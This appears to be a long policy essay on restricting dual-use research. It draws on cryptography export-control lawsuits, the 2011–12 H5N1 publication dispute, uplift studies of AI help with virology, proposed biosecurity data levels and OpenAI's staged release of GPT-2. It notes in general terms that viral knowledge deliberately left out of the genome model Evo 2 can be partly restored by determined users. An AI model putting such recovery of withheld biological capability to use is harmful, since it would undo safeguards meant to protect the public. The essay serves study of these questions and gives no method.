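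The directive is close to a priority rule, but a narrow one. It covers federally funded work at colleges, universities and laboratories, and its definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary research and industrial development, which today include much of the work on the most capable AI models. It ends with an exception for restrictions "provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", and export-control laws are statutes. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that academics were relieved by the directive but that a careful reading revealed a loophole.

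Export rules came to contain two related exclusions, one for published information and one for fundamental research. COGR's *The Goal Protecting Fundamental Research* (2001), a handout from an association of research universities, traces the exclusion for fundamental research to Directive 189. The exclusion for published information is older and owes more to the First Amendment. In its 1981 opinion, the Justice Department said the government may require a licence from a company that contracts to teach a foreign manufacturer how to make weapons parts, because the company is taking part in a transaction. It considered a licence requirement presumptively unconstitutional for a lecturer who is only speaking to an audience that happens to include foreigners.

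The State Department's draft rules of that period already exempted information that anyone could find in a bookshop or public library. The Justice Department's *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984) examines a later draft, which also excluded published information and general mathematics from the definition of controlled "technical data". By the 1990s the Commerce Department's rules for civilian goods excluded publicly available software and the results of fundamental research, but the department refused to apply these exclusions to encryption software. The exclusions became important for AI models in June 2026.

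### Bernstein's lawsuit

As a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, partly to make a political argument. The export rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a fixed-size output from which nobody can recover the input. Snuffle showed how to build an encryption system from any such function, which made the distinction look absurd.

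Bernstein asked the State Department if he needed a licence to publish Snuffle. Officials replied that it was a munition and that he needed a licence for his academic paper, the source code and a set of instructions in English. He sued in February 1995. A few months later the department conceded that he could publish the paper, but not the code or the instructions.

Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code, the text that programmers write, is speech under the First Amendment. In December she ruled that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, a restriction imposed before publication. By then President Clinton had moved the licensing of civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein had to challenge the new rules too. He won again in August 1997, and the government appealed.

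On 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the decision by two votes to one. Judge Fletcher's majority opinion in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) reasoned that cryptographers use source code as mathematicians use equations, to express ideas precisely and let others check them. The government argued that it was regulating the code's function, not the ideas it expressed. Fletcher answered that speech does not lose its protection because it has a little "direct functionality", since computers would soon obey spoken commands and the government could then require licenses for ordinary speech. That answer is stronger now that people direct computers with plain English.

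The licensing system failed because officials had unlimited discretion. They could refuse whenever an export might conflict with "national security and foreign policy interests". They had 90 days to decide or refer a case to the president, but the president had no deadline, and no court could review a refusal. The opinion also shows that the government had to produce little evidence. It never argued that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger the nation. Exporters of other software could claim an exception if the same thing was already available abroad, but exporters of encryption could not, so officials could forbid a publication even if it added no risk.

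Judge Nelson dissented. He accepted that Bernstein used code to discuss ideas, but he thought most people wanted encryption code to encrypt things, and that exporting it was more like supplying a tool than speaking. The rules let people publish code on paper, which supported his view that the rules were aimed at the code's function. However, the government had reserved the right to control printed code that a machine could easily scan.

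Fletcher's opinion stood for less than five months. On 30 September 1999, a majority of the court's active judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel, and Chief Judge Hug (1999) withdrew the opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*. The rehearing never took place. The Commerce Department relaxed its rules on open-source encryption software in January 2000, and the court sent the case back to Patel in April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

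The new rules removed most of the conflict, but Bernstein still found them too burdensome and filed a new complaint. At a hearing in October 2002, a government lawyer promised that the authorities would not enforce several parts of the rules. For instance, collaborators at a conference would not have to email an official each time they changed an algorithm. Patel dismissed the case in 2003 without deciding whether the current rules were constitutional. She told Bernstein he could return to court if he faced a "concrete threat of enforcement", as he reported in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003).

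### Junger's lawsuit

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs were subject to export controls. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained encryption code, but would need a licence for an electronic version if it contained controlled software. The trial judge ruled for the government because he thought code was essentially functional.

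The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, reversed that decision in 2000. In *Junger v. Daley*, Chief Judge Martin (2000) agreed with Fletcher that source code is protected speech, comparing it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can. He differed from Fletcher on the code's function, writing that a court should consider what the code can do when it weighs the government's reasons for restricting it, and that national security may outweigh free speech. The government would have to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule would actually reduce them. Martin found too little evidence to decide, and because the rules had just changed, he sent the case back to the trial court.

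Fletcher asked whether the licensing procedure was fair, which did not require estimating any harm. Martin balanced the competing interests but required real evidence from the government. Neither judge ruled out all licensing. A system with clear criteria, deadlines and access to a court might have satisfied Fletcher, and proof of serious harm might have satisfied Martin. Martin's opinion is the more useful precedent for a defender of research freedom because it survived, even though it gives security more weight.

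### Cryptography as a precedent for AI

Advocates of open research often cite cryptography, and they are right about the value of the research. The ideas that the NSA wanted to keep secret became the basis of secure commerce on the internet. Inman later changed his mind. Corrigan-Gibbs reports that if Inman could decide again, he would ask how quickly researchers could produce systems that protect companies as well as the government. Inman cited the theft of F-35 fighter jet design information as an example of the harm that weak security outside government can do.

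The damage Inman feared was also smaller than he expected, for a reason neither side had emphasised. Good encryption became available, but for many years few people abroad used it, and those who did often made mistakes. Export controls on finished products remained in force for much of this time and may have helped slow its adoption. The period is therefore a fair test of free academic publication, but not of unrestricted exports.

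Hellman turned out to be right about commercial encryption, but he came to think he had decided to fight the NSA for the wrong reason. He had wanted to make an impact and had not stopped to work out what was right. A researcher with a breakthrough has a strong interest in publishing it, just as an intelligence agency has a strong interest in secrecy, so neither is an ideal judge of the risk.

The legal precedent is weaker for AI models than for papers and code. Fletcher relied on the fact that people write source code for other people to read, and she expressly gave no opinion on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes. Snuffle could not encrypt a message until somebody added a hash function and compiled the program. A model's weights are much closer to object code, which fits Mark and Scher's expectation that courts will not protect them. Bernstein won with extensive testimony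 that cryptographers communicate with one another in source code. Similar evidence about weights would be harder to find, although a defender of open weights could reply that scientists study them to learn how models work.

The effects of publishing cryptography research also depend on whether it helps people protect messages or break codes. RSA gave people a new way to protect their messages, and the only loss was to spies, who could no longer read them. Publishing a way to break codes already in use would make people's messages easier to spy on, at least until they replaced those codes. Inman worried about both kinds of research in 1979, but the papers that made open cryptography famous were about protecting messages, whereas the NSA's reported request to two AI companies in 2026 concerned weaknesses.

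## Influenza papers and AI models of biology

Many people find the argument for restriction strongest in biology. A pathogen can spread to anyone, whereas a flaw in a code hurts the people who use it. Vaccines also take months to test and manufacture. The best-known dispute over publishing research on pathogens began in 2011, when two teams of virologists submitted papers on bird flu.

### The H5N1 dispute

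By 2011 the bird flu virus H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison each produced altered versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects.

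That autumn the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee that advises the US government, reviewed the manuscripts. As NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains, the board thought the main result was important because nobody had known whether H5N1 could evolve to spread among mammals, and health officials needed to know that it could. But the board feared that the details would let others make such a virus. In Bostrom's terms, it wanted to publish the idea and withhold the data. In December it recommended leaving the details out of the published papers and, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*, giving the full versions only to selected scientists. The advice was not binding, but the NIH agreed with it and both journals held off publishing, as CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reported.

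The World Health Organization discussed the papers with experts in February 2012, and the research teams then revised them and supplied more data. The board met again on 29 and 30 March and reversed itself. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some further clarifications.

The majority now thought that neither paper would help anyone do harm in the near future, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. New information from the field had also persuaded them that knowledge of the mutations could help officials monitor wild viruses and choose vaccines to stockpile. They also worried that other countries would stop cooperating on flu if the United States seemed to withhold useful health information.

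The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's viruses did appear to combine the two properties, and that his paper could enable misuse soon. They also expected little immediate benefit, since existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible flu before it spread. The dispute was therefore partly factual, since the eighteen members had read the same manuscripts and questioned the same authors but disagreed about what the viruses could do.

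The board also had a practical reason for reversing its advice. According to CTV News, export-control laws would have made it impossible to share the missing details with the scientists who needed them, and one member said the board would otherwise have preferred to keep to its original advice. The export exclusion for published research does not cover details withheld for security reasons. The board had wanted to share the details only with those scientists, but under the law it had to choose between full publication and near-total secrecy. It asked the government to create a way to share sensitive results with people who had a legitimate need for them.

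The board's stated test was close to a priority rule. It supported unrestricted communication unless somebody could directly misuse the information to pose "a significant and near-term risk", or the danger was so great that no benefit could justify it. The US health secretary accepted the new advice on 20 April.

The Dutch government separately told Fouchier that he needed an export licence before he could send the revised manuscript to *Science*, because European rules on dual-use goods also cover technical information about dangerous pathogens. Those rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, but officials decided that neither exemption applied. Fouchier applied under protest and received the licence in late April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Erasmus still challenged the licence requirement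 in court. A district court sided with the government in 2013, and in 2015 an appeals court set that ruling aside without deciding whether scientists need such a licence.

The government granted the licence and the paper appeared, so the licence did not make anyone safer. The case showed how much the exemption for basic research depends on how an official interprets "basic". Nobody is known to have used either paper to cause harm, which is mildly reassuring but is little evidence of how close anyone came.

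### Controls on funding

Journals are poorly placed to stop dangerous research. By the time an editor sees a manuscript, the virus already exists and could escape from the laboratory, even if the paper is never published. NSABB argued in 2012 that officials should identify such problems early in a project. The day before the board announced its reversal, the US government had published a policy to do this, which required agencies to review the dual-use research they funded on certain especially dangerous pathogens and toxins.

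In October 2014, after several accidents with dangerous microbes at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. The pause lasted until December 2017. The Department of Health and Human Services then began reviewing proposed experiments that might create an enhanced pandemic pathogen before deciding whether to fund them. It reviewed very few projects and kept the reviewers' names secret, so outsiders could not easily tell whether it was being too strict or too lax.

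A broader policy, announced in May 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed the executive order directing agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Officials had 120 days to replace the 2024 policy, and they missed the deadline. Under the order, offending institutions could also lose federal research money for up to five years, and officials were to produce a plan to deal with research that the government does not fund.

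Controlling research through funding avoids most of the constitutional problems the NSA faced over cryptography, because nobody has a right to a grant. It can still end a line of research when the only laboratories able to do the work depend on federal money, but it doesn't stop privately funded laboratories.

In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) regard that gap as one of several faults in the American system. US policy on dual-use research depends on whether scientists can "reasonably anticipate" that an experiment will produce a more infectious pathogen, which leaves a lot to individual judgment. A rule this vague can let a dangerous project through or hold up a harmless one. The NIH has often overseen research that it also funds. Scientists who want access to restricted genetic data can wait months for a decision and have little chance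 of appealing it.

### What the makers of Evo 2 left out

AI models are a new kind of result for biologists to publish. A genome model learns patterns in DNA much as a language model learns patterns in text. Evo 2, from the nonprofit Arc Institute, the chipmaker NVIDIA and several universities, was trained on more than 9.3 trillion nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) from over 128,000 genomes. In tests on variants of a gene linked to breast cancer, it predicted with over 90 per cent accuracy which mutations were harmless and which might cause disease. It can also design new genomes. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) announced that the team was publishing the training data, the code and the model's weights.

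The team made one large exception. It left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, other animals and plants, because it did not want an open model to enable people to design dangerous human viruses. Since the team would have no control over downloaded copies, it tried to make sure the model never learned about the excluded viruses.

The exclusion worked as intended in the published model, which performed poorly on viruses that infect humans. But Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* that such exclusions may not be very effective by themselves, because in some cases a determined user can quickly recover the missing knowledge. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors also found that a user could restore part of it.

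Exclusion therefore deters casual misuse, but how much it hinders experts is uncertain. It may still be worthwhile if it does little harm to science, but it does hinder virologists somewhat, since those who study viruses to prevent disease need the same knowledge that Evo 2's makers left out. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*, which presents a model built for virology, attributes the limited use of AI in that field partly to biosafety concerns.

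Other developers have handled viruses in different ways. *Protein Set Transformer* reports that the makers of the protein model ESM3-open also removed viral data, and that the public website for AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins, does not process certain viral proteins. *Protein Set Transformer* presents a model that was itself trained on viruses, but judges the risk low, partly because only 0.2 per cent of those viruses infect humans. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* justifies keeping data on human pathogens on the grounds that its models analyse sequences and do not generate them. Each of these judgments may be right, but each was made by the people who wanted to publish the model. *The time window before biological AI spreads* also raises the problem of private and state-controlled datasets, since outsiders cannot easily tell what a model trained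 on them can do.

Scientists also disagree about how much genome models can already create. *AI just created a virus not found in nature* (Kovac, August 2026) reported on viruses designed with AI that attack bacteria. Doctors might one day use such viruses against infections that resist antibiotics, though some scientists feared misuse of the technique. The blogger eukaryote, who has academic training in these viruses, answered in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (2026) that the novelty was exaggerated. Eukaryote compared the genome model to a language model that has seen many copies of a famous poem and produces a slightly garbled version without having learned to write poetry. Yet eukaryote wanted the researchers to stop "while we're ahead". Someone can doubt that a capability exists today and still think it unwise to develop it, but a rule that required evidence of present danger would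 not stop the work.

### Studies of whether AI helps

Several studies bear on Yann LeCun's claim that chatbots add little to the risk of biological weapons. They compare people given AI models with people who have only the internet. The difference between the groups is called uplift.

Written tests suggest that the models know enough to be useful. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But rescuing a failed experiment is harder than answering an exam question about it, particularly for someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

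The best evidence on laboratory work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Earlier laboratory trials had ten or fewer participants or were short. This one recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus, and the judges did not know who had used AI.

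Only four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three central tasks. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no benefit and more than a doubling.

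In another sign of modest help, the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, though this rarely led to a finished result. Over the eight weeks, its members became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people in the other group became more convinced that AI would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

These results seem to favour LeCun, but people have drawn opposite lessons from them. One explanation is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot easily get from text. Another is that the models of mid-2025 gave bad advice. To investigate, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) worked with colleagues at the research organisations SecureBio and RAND on *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, which examines the participants' conversations and notebooks. They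 concentrated on one task that required participants to plan before doing any practical work.

The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as having planned correctly. Only 12 of them completed the task, so a lack of manual skill looked like the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 people had followed a plan that could have worked, which would put the success rate at the practical stage as high as 41 per cent, about twice what it had seemed. The models had often given wrong advice, including several mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. Still, more than half of the people with a workable plan failed, so practical skill evidently mattered too.

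The gains from AI are much larger when no laboratory is involved. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of questions and computer exercises. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy, and 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. With AI, they were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. They beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, but did worse than the models alone.

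People with scientific training may be a greater concern than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* predicts that AI will help specialists in neighbouring fields fill gaps in their knowledge, and help specialists in the relevant field work faster and troubleshoot better. In a 2026 test by Anthropic, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on written plans when they had AI and 0.37 when they had only the internet, but even their best plans had flaws. A laboratory trial with experienced people would be more informative than another with beginners, but harder to recruit for and to justify.

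All of these studies compare AI with ordinary internet access. But people can already use existing models, so anyone deciding whether to release another needs to compare it with those. In November 2026 the AI company Reflection tried to do this before releasing the weights of its Beam model. Novices planned a hypothetical biological project with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, without knowing which (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Reflection asked the right question about marginal risk, but the trial was small, involved no laboratory work and produced no statistically significant result. The company treated the trial as only one input to its decision and has started laboratory trials for more capable models.

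People who favour restriction warn against being reassured by such results. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments exaggerate the importance of tacit knowledge, and cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the difficult chemistry needed for a bomb. The case shows that a determined person can teach himself a lot, although chemistry and virology may differ in how much practice they require. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience with their colleagues to argue that some forms of misuse need only basic skills, so an attacker's inexperience offers little protection.

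It is also unclear how a given amount of uplift would change the danger. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a finding of fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. Hong's trial found nothing close to a fivefold effect, but a doubling would matter a great deal if the outbreak could kill millions of people.

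On this evidence, a government that had to prove real harm, as Judge Martin required in *Junger*, would have trouble justifying a ban on the chatbots of mid-2025. A ban on those of late 2026 might be easier to justify, but nobody has published a comparable trial of them. Hong's team finished its experiment in August 2025 and published in February 2026, after companies had released newer models. Regulators who wait for results of this quality will always be relying on evidence about older models, but the alternative is to rely on written tests, which appear to overstate how much AI helps in a laboratory.

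### Restricting a narrow band of data

Bloomfield and colleagues propose restricting the data used to train models. Computing power and AI software are widely available, but detailed data on how viruses behave comes from expensive experiments by specialists. If dangerous abilities depend on that data, controlling a small amount of it might achieve more than controlling thousands of models. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed data controls in principle at a 2025 conference, held on the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar meeting where biologists drew up safety guidelines for genetic engineering.

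The proposal sorts data into five "Biosecurity Data Levels" and would leave the great majority of biological data at level 0. Its examples are provisional.

| Level | What it covers, in general terms | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below | Anyone |
| 1 | Basic data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | People with managed access, whose use is logged |
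| 2 | Data on the behaviour of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | People whose identity has been checked |
| 3 | Data on the behaviour of viruses that infect humans | People with approval for a particular use |
| 4 | Data on variants more dangerous to humans than natural viruses | People who have passed a screening beforehand |

At the top two levels, researchers would work in a secure computing environment, sending their programs to the data and taking away only checked results. British health researchers already analyse patient records this way, but nobody has shown that the method works for training very large AI models.

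An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules and review the most worrying experiments. The rules would apply to private laboratories as well as those with government grants. Scientists would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal to a neutral body. These safeguards would correct most of the faults that Judge Fletcher found in the encryption licensing rules. A law that stopped scientists from publishing their own unclassified data would still face a constitutional challenge, but it would be much easier to defend in court than the encryption rules were.

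The restrictions would cover only new data, since nobody can withdraw data that is already public. They also depend on the idea that a model needs specialised data to acquire a specialised ability, an assumption the proposal identifies as uncertain. If future models can predict how viruses behave from ordinary genetic sequences, the levels will be set wrongly. A shorter version in *Science*, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), therefore recommends that governments regularly reassess the restrictions and preserve open access in almost every other field.

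A more immediate difficulty arises at the start of an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia researcher, looks at the early months of the pandemic. Scientists shared the genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020, and within weeks laboratories around the world were studying how it entered human cells. Vaccine designers used this work before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of the data might have belonged at level 3 or 4.

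Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. But in January 2020 nobody knew how significant the outbreak would become, and a panel of experts would have had to decide before it had the facts. An exemption that begins automatically when doctors report a new human disease, and lasts until the board ends it, would avoid the wait for that decision. It would also leave the most sensitive data open at a time of great public alarm, but in an epidemic that is probably the smaller risk.

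The proposal could help open science in one respect, because developers who cannot obtain the most dangerous data have less reason to keep their models closed. The US government's priorities may be a greater obstacle to the proposal than scientists' objections. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) contrasts the proposal with the Trump administration's desire to move fast and with its Genesis Mission, a programme to train AI systems on huge collections of scientific data.

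### Whether attack outpaces defence

All these restrictions rest on the belief that attackers have the advantage in biology, a belief Dario Amodei also relies on in the dispute over open-weight models. An attacker needs only one pathogen that works, while defenders have to notice it, develop a vaccine, prove that the vaccine is safe, manufacture billions of doses and persuade people to take them.

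The COVID-19 pandemic supports part of this. Companies had candidate vaccines within weeks of seeing the virus's genome, but regulators in Europe and North America did not authorise any until December 2020. Trials and manufacturing took up most of the time in between. AI that designs vaccines faster would therefore shorten a stage that was already short, and an attacker would not need to run clinical trials.

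AI can help more if it allows scientists to prepare a vaccine before an outbreak. Researchers at the University of Cambridge used AI to design a vaccine against many coronaviruses at once. *Researchers Are Using AI to Create Vaccines—and It's Working* (Cara, June 2026) reports that the vaccine passed its first human trial, in which it appeared safe and produced an immune response to several of the viruses. The team hopes to do the same for flu and Ebola. A small trial in healthy volunteers cannot show that a vaccine prevents disease, but a broad vaccine already in storage would remove much of the attacker's advantage in speed. This research depends on detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses, so a badly drawn restriction could delay vaccines that would make restriction less necessary.

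The benefit to surveillance is easier to overstate. In 2012 the majority of NSABB expected the flu papers to help officials recognise dangerous mutations in the wild. The minority replied that the virus might evolve differently in nature than in the laboratory, and that watching for the published mutations could distract officials from more important ones. A result helps surveillance only if somebody is collecting samples and can act on what they find. Without such a system, publishing the details does little for defenders but could still help an attacker.

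Some defences don't require anyone to withhold research. Companies that make DNA to order already check requests for dangerous sequences and refer suspicious ones to a person for review. This is the kind of control on use that LeCun favours, applied when information becomes a physical object. It can fail if a supplier doesn't take part or the check misses something, so it strengthens the case for leaving ordinary biology open but doesn't settle what to do about the most dangerous data.

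There are also more ways to share sensitive work than in 2012, when NSABB had to choose between publishing everything and sharing almost nothing. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* offered eligible university laboratories sponsored access to a life sciences model, which is a form of structured access. But OpenAI decides which laboratories are eligible, whereas Bloomfield and colleagues would give scientists who are refused data the right to appeal to someone independent.

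## GPT-2 and the question of when withholding a model helps

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a small laboratory in San Francisco, announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to release it. OpenAI had trained the model on text from 8 million web pages to predict the next word, and it could continue almost any opening for several coherent paragraphs. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, it gave a reasonable result about half the time. It also made odd mistakes, such as describing fires burning under water.

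OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists misuses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, fake social media posts and spam. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of GPT-2, but withheld the full model's weights, training code and data. It said it was "not sure" this was the right decision. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped that fewer organisations would do so at first and that people would have more time to discuss what such models might do.

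### Four releases in nine months

In May OpenAI adopted staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time, and privately shared the largest ones with research partners. One partner, Cornell University, surveyed readers on how credible they found GPT-2's text. The table gives each version's size in parameters, the individual numbers that make up a model's weights.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | Credibility score out of 10 |
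|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | – |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

OpenAI cited the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model. By the same measure, the August release was riskier, since it raised the score by more than three times as much, and it came just as other research was making OpenAI "more cautious". In one group of readers, 72 per cent had judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had selected some of GPT-2's samples, as a propagandist would, so the 72 per cent reflects the work of a human and a model together.

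Another partner, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on extremist writing. These models could produce propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism or anarchism. The work showed that such misuse was possible but did not show that anyone was attempting it.

OpenAI also built a detector, which identified about 95 per cent of the full model's text. Most of the text such a detector flagged could still be by people, because people wrote most of what was online in 2019. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine wrote 100 of 10,000 articles, and that a detector judges both kinds correctly 95 per cent of the time. It would flag 95 articles by the machine and 495 by people. OpenAI thought that a working system would probably need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate. It published the detector to help researchers, although it knew that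 this would also help people evade detection.

In November the company reported "no strong evidence of misuse". Perhaps GPT-2 was never very dangerous, or perhaps holding back the larger versions had worked. People may also have misused the model without anyone noticing, because its text was hard to detect.

### How quickly others caught up

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had published a full-size model. Some had deliberately followed OpenAI's example. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a medium-sized version of its own text generator. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI initially held back the large versions of Grover, which they had designed to write fake news so they could study how to detect it.

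Connor Leahy, working alone, came close to ending this restraint. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, dated 6 June, Leahy (2019) described how to replicate the model. A week later, in *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, Leahy announced a decision not to release the copy, which had turned out weaker than even OpenAI's small version. Leahy's *Addendum* explains that the copy might still save someone a good deal of computing in building a better one, and that releasing it would undermine the case for caution.

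Later in August, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published a full-sized copy of GPT-2 in *OpenGPT-2*. Two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling had built it by adapting Grover's code. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google provided it. The copy predicted text about as well as the original on most of the datasets the students tried. That month, the chipmaker Nvidia also trained a model of the same kind with 8.3 billion parameters.

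For about six months, therefore, nobody could download a full-sized GPT-2. By the time OpenAI released its own in November, other developers had already published larger models. OpenAI kept to its schedule so that later developers could learn from one complete staged release.

### Critics and defenders

MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports an argument from Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because the best tool for spotting GPT-2's text was GPT-2. The argument has some merit, since OpenAI found that training a detector on larger models' text made it more reliable. But OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples from each size of the model in May, so researchers had a lot of text to work with while the weights stayed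 private.

Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought that staged release achieved little for a model so easy to copy, but might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, applauded the gradual approach and questioned "all the fanfare". The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company because fake media had never been so easy to produce and people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, saw the main purpose as practice. He expected that researchers would one day need to know how to handle far more consequential work, and he thought somebody had to create the first examples.

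Later models have made the fear of GPT-2 itself outdated. By 2024 anyone could download much larger models, and *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) reports that training one of GPT-2's class cost about $20. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot made public in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost 1,900 times as many as GPT-2. Looking back on the decision, Clark, by then at Anthropic, recalled a traders' saying that the market can stay irrational longer than you can stay solvent, meaning that someone can correctly predict what is coming but misjudge when. *GPT2, Five Years On* quotes his conclusion that more people, including some linked to governments, should track what AI systems can do. In 2019, such tracking might have shown how soon propagandists could get something similar to GPT-2, though not whether they wanted it.

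Few developers have since copied OpenAI's timetable. The image generator Stable Diffusion launched in 2022 as a hosted service, with its weights due for release later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days. Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that there is no standard interval between stages, and that serious research on a model's social effects can take months or years. Moonshot waited 11 days between offering Kimi K3 as a service and publishing its weights.

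Staged release also gives the developer a lot of power over its critics, because the developer chooses who gets early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose instead. Outside auditors could then report unflattering results without fear that the company would end their access.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

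In 2019, both sides borrowed arguments from computer security. OpenAI called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure". *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a fast.ai post arguing for release, took its title from "zero-day", the term for a software flaw that attackers can use before the maker has a fix. Aaron Gokaslan, the other Brown student, pointed out that software makers often get only about a month's warning before researchers publish a flaw, which raises the question of why a language model should need several months.

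In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) doubted that the comparison held. They set out what determines whether publishing a result helps people who want to misuse it more than people who want to prevent misuse.

Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have had the knowledge anyway, through their own research or from each other, or if they cannot understand it or lack the means to apply it. It most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the result but not to discover it. Who falls in that zone depends on what the researchers publish. A new idea helps strong teams that had not quite reached it, code helps less skilled people, and weights help those who could not afford to train the model.

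The same considerations apply to defenders, but two others matter just as much. A warning is useful only if a fix exists, and a fix protects people only if it spreads. Software usually meets both conditions, since fixes often take only weeks and spread automatically. Software also has so many flaws that defenders learn something new from a report of a particular one, and attackers might well have found it on their own.

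Flaws in other fields can be harder to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing the locks by hand in every affected building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, although his behavior was normal by the standards of his own field.

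Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI would often resemble the locks, because it can imitate people and so exploit the ways they normally deal with each other. They cite criminals who used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive by phone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch and few would want to. Software that detected fake voices might have to listen to everyone's calls. Detection can also fail against an attacker who adapts. When Grover's makers discarded the articles their detector caught, the detector was less able to identify the rest.

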